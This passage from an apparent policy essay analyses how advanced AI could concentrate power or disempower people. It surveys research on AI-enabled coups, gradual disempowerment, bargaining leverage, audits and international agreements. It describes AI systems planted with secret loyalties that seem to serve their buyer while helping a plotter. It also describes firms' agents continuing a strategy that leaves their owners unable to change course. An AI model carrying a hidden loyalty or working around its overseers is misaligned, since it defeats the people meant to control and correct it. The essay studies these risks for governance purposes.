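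That condition is reasonable in that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place. But if every company adopts the same rule, nobody has to pause in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. That is also when companies have the least time to check their systems. At a conference in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised companies that will slow down only if others do, according to Financial Express. OpenAI's own pauses show that a developer doesn't have to wait for the others, though stopping one kind of training for two weeks is much easier than stopping for a year.

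A rule that binds all of them would remove part of this pressure. The leaders of Finland and Norway proposed one in September, in a declaration that calls for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail safety and control tests. Such a rule would face the same problem with borders as control of compute. But it would apply before a benefits office, a bank or an airline has come to rely on the system, when refusing to switch it on is much easier than switching it off would be later.

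## If the machines obey, who is in control?

Suppose researchers solve all the technical problems. The city's agents do exactly what their operator asks, officials can see what the agents are aiming at, and the agents stop as soon as someone presses the off switch. The tenants could still be badly off. If the finance director tells the agents to refuse every doubtful claim, they will do it reliably, and no caseworker is left to apply the rule leniently.

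*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to dominate all of humanity. It argues that a fully aligned AGI will cause great harm if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals, because it will pursue those goals. Mohseni's model can also describe this case. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it become the stronger party in the model, and the number that represented the AI's alignment now represents how much those people care about everyone else.

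### Who controls the bottleneck?

Mohseni proves that in his model, people have leverage over the owners of obedient AI systems only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. So in this model, the AI's need for electricity, chips and repairs doesn't by itself give people in general any leverage.

Suppose a data centre needs river water for cooling and would gain $100 million a year from it. Only one town can supply the water, and it could earn $20 million a year by using the water for something else. The two sides will agree on a price between $20 million and $100 million. Now suppose three identical towns can each supply all the water. If one asks for $60 million, another can offer $50 million, and the towns can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $20 million. The data centre needs the water as much as before, but the towns gain almost nothing by selling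 it. They may be worse off than before AI if AI has ruined the farms that used to pay $30 million for the water.

The towns could avoid this by selling their water through a joint board, as workers bargain through a union. But most people offer work that somebody else could do, and a million people are harder to organise than three towns. AI could therefore depend on a million people without any of them having much power over its owners.

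In an example that Mohseni computes, a small group that controls what the AI depends on does better than before AI, even without any alignment, until the AI is nearly independent of people. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned long before that point. If governments regulate AI through compute, an agency that licenses chips would have leverage over AI companies, but residents would benefit only if the agency used that leverage on their behalf. Mohseni therefore recommends treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety.

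### A coup with fewer accomplices

A small group with obedient AI could also use it to seize the state. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. According to a summary of the report, even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A plotter has to worry that these people will refuse.

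Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, so a president could order an automated force to surround parliament without having to persuade any soldiers. Someone at an AI developer could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the ministry that bought it but helps the plotter seize power. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power before anyone else can respond. Forethought, which published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

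This argument is about future systems and doesn't establish how likely such a coup is, but it does show why perfect obedience isn't always desirable. If an automated force refuses illegal orders, its commander has less control over it and everyone else is safer. Such a force could refuse to attack parliament and still be corrigible in one important respect, if it accepted being switched off. The commander would then have no army, which is much better than an army that fights on its own initiative.

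The difficulty is deciding who can change the list of orders that the force refuses. If the president can change the list alone, it offers no protection from the president. If a change needs the agreement of parliament and a court, it takes longer both to abuse the list and to correct a mistake in it. Engineers can build either arrangement, but they can't decide which one a country should have.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent suppliers. If an army uses three suppliers, a secret loyalty planted by one gives the plotter control of only part of the force. The rules against misuse seem weaker on their own, because a project's leaders would enforce them and are also among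 the most likely plotters. Someone outside the project would need to be able to check whether the leaders follow the rules.

### Concentration without a coup

Power could also concentrate without anybody seizing it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", because states and companies that live on income from AI have less reason to invest in people, just as rulers who live on oil do. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, emphasises in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that elites needn't do anything illegitimate and can let competition continue while everyone else loses influence. He expects a coup to concentrate power more extremely, but a coup also gives people something definite to resist.

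Davidson expects income from AI to go to the owners of capital by default. To spread it more widely, he suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the return. A resident with $200,000 invested at 5 per cent would have $10,000 a year, and wouldn't depend on the council's next budget. This is better than a monthly payment that officials can threaten to stop, but somebody still has to protect the resident's property if the government or a powerful company tries to take it.

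The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni summarises, is more confident about property. He thinks people could live on the income from what they own as long as everybody accepts the same law. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts this. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described a small group of people who own, on paper, a machine economy hundreds of times larger than today's but neither run nor understand it. He worries that nobody would have much reason to respect their claims, though he admits he has no decisive argument against people collecting a small rent forever.

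### Two firms

Kulveit and colleagues think that competition could push people out of the decisions that matter even if power isn't concentrated at the start and every person and company has an AI system that obeys them perfectly.

Two hypothetical firms, Northgate and Southgate, arrange repairs for landlords, and each has half the market. Northgate's agents choose the contractors and agree the prices. Southgate's agents do the same work, but a manager has to approve every deal, so customers wait until the next morning and pay slightly more. If Southgate loses 5 per cent of its remaining customers to Northgate every month, its market share falls from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent in two years.

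None of the agents has disobeyed anyone. Southgate's owners can dismiss the managers, or keep them and lose the business. Northgate's owners could introduce approvals, but they would lose customers to a firm that didn't require them.

Duvenaud expects the same thing to happen in politics. Politicians will promise to keep people in the loop, but competition will make the promise too hard to keep. Voters will then choose someone who promises it more loudly, with the same result. He worries less about one party staying in power than about every party facing the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that those who don't put gaining power first will tend to lose influence to those who do, even if their AI is aligned.

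*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that the change could be hard to reverse. Each time an institution bypasses people to save time, it loses some of its ability to judge for itself. Eventually, people still have their votes and formal authority but no longer know enough to contest a decision. This is a scenario for the middle of the century, not a finding, but something similar could easily happen at Southgate once its last manager has left.

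### The case for handing over decisions

Southgate can instead stop approving individual deals while its owners keep the profits and the right to change the agents' goals. Davidson argues that a person could compete perfectly well by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible without oversight, and then spending the money as he likes. Southgate would then be as fast as Northgate. Its owners would no longer be involved in each deal, but they might still have everything they need to control the firm.

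Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control. Chin and colleagues' definition of control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them supports his argument. A tenant who wants a warm flat by winter may be more likely to get one if her AI deals with the landlord, the builders and the grant application than if she does it all herself. Davidson thinks that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a better-motivated and more competent system could be a grave mistake.

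This argument is strong when people already know what they want, but weaker when they find out by taking part. Tenants who argue at a council meeting about whether to build on a park may change their minds about what the park is for. An AI could predict the result of that discussion, but Davidson himself considers the possibility that a good future requires people to actually have the discussion.

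Davidson's second argument is that people would see the danger coming. If developers have solved alignment, the leaders of the main AI companies and states can ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their policies are heading. He asks why a few dozen people with such advice would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power. Cooperation is easier in a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly.

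Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both keep people in charge of their armies, and 1 point if both hand control to AI. If only one hands over control, it gains 5 points that year and the other gains nothing. In a single year, each country does better by handing over control, whatever the other does. But if the other country does the same from the second year on, the first gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three years instead of 9. The threat of retaliation makes cooperation possible, unless a single year's advantage is enough to defeat the other country for good.

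Owners and voters could also change course. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic points out that shareholders today often have little idea what their companies do, yet still get most of the surplus. He asks how they would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could use it to tax AI's output and pay for a basic income. But this assumes that a government would still have to obey a vote, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

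Finally, Davidson thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it better once it begins, and to use AI to help solve it. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work until later. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Both estimates are personal guesses, and we can't compare them directly because Duvenaud's isn't limited to cases where AI is aligned.

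### Why good advice might not be enough

Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have with world wars. He also thinks formal ownership can long outlast the power that came with it. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs. They still missed out on most of the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings likewise lost their absolute power and became figureheads.

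The comparison with the aristocracy is useful because it shows that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. But the landowners mostly had no stake in the new source of wealth, while the people Davidson describes would own the AI. The comparison with kings is weaker, because English kings seem to have lost power through a series of takeovers rather than a gradual loss that nobody noticed. Parliament's side fought a war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Their successors therefore had good reason to give up power peacefully.

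Duvenaud also questions whether everyone would have an equally good AI. He thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have systems powerful enough to organise a coup or even an effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves. A tenant's AI might then obey her perfectly but be much less capable than the city's.

Duvenaud expects governments to restrict people's freedom because their activism would be so effective. Most people today can't block roads all day because they have jobs. If 30 or 40 per cent of them had no work and lived on a basic income, they would have plenty of time to protest, and AI to help them organise. He also fears that people would turn against one another. If a fixed budget of $100 million supports 10,000 residents, every extra dollar for one group comes from another. He concedes that residents could instead cooperate to get a larger budget.

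According to the discussion of the paper, one of its co-authors thinks limits on AI rights will be the first safeguard to break down. If AI systems could own property, Southgate's profits might no longer go to people at all. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to this, since an AI that earns money for its owner can compete just as well. He accepts that it might happen because people come to sympathise with the systems they use. He would want a person to ultimately own any AI-run company unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

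A more basic problem is that people may not ask for good advice, or may ignore it. A participant in the same discussion points out that Hugo Chávez could have asked some of the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and asks why access to AI would have changed the outcome. A junior official may never ask an AI whether a rule is harmful. She is more likely to ask what the standard procedure is, and her boss may ask which decision is least likely to embarrass him. The AI can answer both truthfully without anyone learning that the rule is harmful.

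Davidson found a related problem when he tried to make the strongest case against his own view. Companies might stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer to hear that they are right, and governments might prefer systems that justify what they already want to do. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it isn't very likely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

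People who listen to good advice might preserve some human influence even if most people ignore it. Paul Christiano makes an argument of this kind in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. If people own 99 per cent of the world's resources but use only a tenth of them to influence the long-term future, an unaligned AI that owns 1 per cent and uses all of it could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. That is a large loss, but it happens only once. If only 1 per cent of people followed their advisers' advice, human influence might shrink a hundredfold, and only a minority of people would still have any influence over the future.

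### Aligned with whom?

Part of this dispute is over what "aligned" means. Suppose Northgate's agents work out that their strategy will eventually leave the owners unable to change course. What the agents do next depends on what the developer has aligned them with.

| What "aligned" means | What Northgate's agents do |
|---|---|
| They carry out their operator's instructions | Continue, because the instruction was to win customers |
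| They pursue the firm's success | Continue, because the firm grows faster without interference from its owners |
| They serve the owners' long-term interests and tell them the truth | Warn the owners and suggest how to keep control |
| They serve people in general | Warn the owners, and also consider the tenants and contractors |

When Duvenaud says that solving alignment wouldn't save us, he means roughly the first row, where AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals. Davidson's truthful advisers belong in the third row. He says that the theory of gradual disempowerment is most useful if developers learn how to align AI but don't choose to make it truthful and align it with human interests. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about systems that only follow instructions.

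They still disagree about whether people would choose the third kind of system and how much people could achieve with it. A truthful adviser can tell Southgate's owners that competition is pushing both firms in a bad direction, but it can't make Northgate slow down. It could help the two firms negotiate, perhaps much better than people can today. Whether that is enough depends on how much each firm gives up by cooperating, which nobody has measured for a world with such advisers.

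The third row also protects only the owners. Davidson accepts this. He expects people who own capital or hold formal power to keep it, while others may lose their influence. His main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that they haven't shown how everyone would lose control. He seems right, because a few owners with good advice could probably look after themselves. But a tenant without shares loses her influence whether the owners keep control or not, so for most people the two outcomes may be much the same.

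### Rules that apply to every firm

A law could require both firms to have a manager approve every deal, so that Southgate would no longer lose customers by doing so. But a law protects people only if someone enforces it. Mohseni points out that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose alignment then matters, or a constraint inside the AI, which is itself a form of alignment. While the enforcers are still human, we can ask whether they need the people they are supposed to protect.

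Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can limit the power they give to AI even if they can't limit how capable it becomes. The city's agents might be brilliant at spotting fraud but have no permission to close a file. This is a good reply to the idea that capable systems inevitably end up in charge, because somebody has to give them access to the payment system first. But whoever gives the permission can extend it. If only the city enforces the limit, it can drop the limit in the next budget crisis. If the law sets the limit, a court has to enforce it, and the tenants' protection depends on judges the council can't dismiss.

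*All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, applies a similar idea to society as a whole. It argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character can't replace the democratic process. The essay credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. It also admits that the trend is towards concentration, since more capable systems need ever larger data centres that only a few organisations can afford. Dividing power among these organisations would make it harder for one to dominate the others, but residents might still have little say over any of them.

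### When the law requires a person

The law can also reserve certain decisions for people. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, though with several exceptions. A tenant who receives an unlawful automated refusal can complain to a regulator or go to court. Regulators and courts still rely on people, but they can act only if she knows how the city made the decision.

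A rule that no refusal is valid without a caseworker's signature adds a check, and it also means the city needs caseworkers again. The law has then created a bottleneck of the kind that gives people leverage in Mohseni's model. If one caseworker won't sign, the city can find another who will, but all of them together could stop the refusals. They would have this leverage even if the agents could do the whole job better.

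A law requiring a caseworker to sign each refusal would also be fragile. The signature is needed only because the law requires it, so a council that finds caseworkers expensive has a reason to lobby against the law. Southgate's owners would likewise save money if parliament abolished the managers' jobs. A rule like this is safest while voters can still punish a government that repeals it. It also does little good if the caseworker signs hundreds of refusals a day without reading them, as tired reviewers often do.

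### Auditors and evaluators

Independent auditors could check whether companies follow such rules and whether their systems have secret loyalties. If a state law requires the audits, the state's attorney general and the courts usually enforce it. Most US states elect their attorney general, who therefore depends directly on voters. Auditors, however, depend on whoever pays them, and a company that can choose its own auditor can replace a strict one. This is much less of a problem if a regulator assigns the auditors.

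The auditors might also need AI to read millions of records. If they rented it from the company they were auditing, or from one whose models make similar mistakes, they might approve the problems they were supposed to find. To stay independent, an audit office therefore needs people who can check some of the work themselves, even if AI does most of it.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months instead of visiting once a year, which could greatly change what the evaluator finds. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. An embedded evaluator could also see how staff respond to alarms and whether the company's leaders follow their own rules.

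An outside evaluator can find a problem without having the power to stop it. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company decides what the evaluator can see and can end the arrangement. The evaluator's main sanction is publicity, which works as long as the company needs customers, employees or investors who would mind. A company whose AI does nearly all its work has fewer employees who could resign in protest. The evaluator's warning would then matter only if it went to a regulator with the legal power to halt the work.

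### Agreements between governments

A national law can't prevent firms from losing business to competitors in countries without such a law. Governments could agree on common limits, but there is no world police force, so they would have to enforce the limits against each other, for example by restricting trade or withholding chips.

They would first need to know whether the others were complying. Davidson describes how two countries could fail at this even if both have excellent AI. Country 1's AI can't be sure that country 2's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. Country 2 refuses, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to country 1. Country 2 could check the inspecting AI first, but that would mean looking inside country 1's system, and country 1 has the same objection. Inspectors could avoid some of this by counting chips instead of examining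 code, although that reveals little about what the chips are doing.

Even a successful agreement might not help residents much. Two governments that fear each other's automated armies could keep their promises for decades because each needs the other's cooperation, even if neither needs that of its own citizens. The agreement could limit the arms race while both governments ignored their voters. To protect residents, it would need rules on how governments treat them, which are harder to enforce because a country that breaks them mainly harms its own people.

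### Which jobs should people keep?

All these controls depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, so a society may want to keep people in some jobs even when AI could do them better. This matters most for soldiers, police officers, judges and the technicians who can shut down a data centre. Automating parking permits does little to weaken people's ability to refuse, but if a city replaces the officers who carry out evictions with machines, its council no longer has to worry about officers refusing an illegal order.

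Keeping these jobs human has drawbacks. Police officers make mistakes, take bribes and sometimes obey terrible orders, and a country with a human army may lose to one with a better automated army. An aligned AI might well treat a tenant more fairly than an officer would. But a government can replace a whole automated force with one update, while it has to persuade, threaten or replace thousands of human officers one by one.

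The best time to make such rules is while governments and companies still need people for other reasons. Lo and Zhao warn that people may have less opportunity to build institutions that influence AI as the systems become more autonomous. Davidson's advice to wait until the problem is clearer is reasonable for details that people can change later, such as the level of a tax. Waiting is riskier for deciding who commands the police, because by the time the danger is obvious, the people who would have to change the rule may no longer be able to enforce it.
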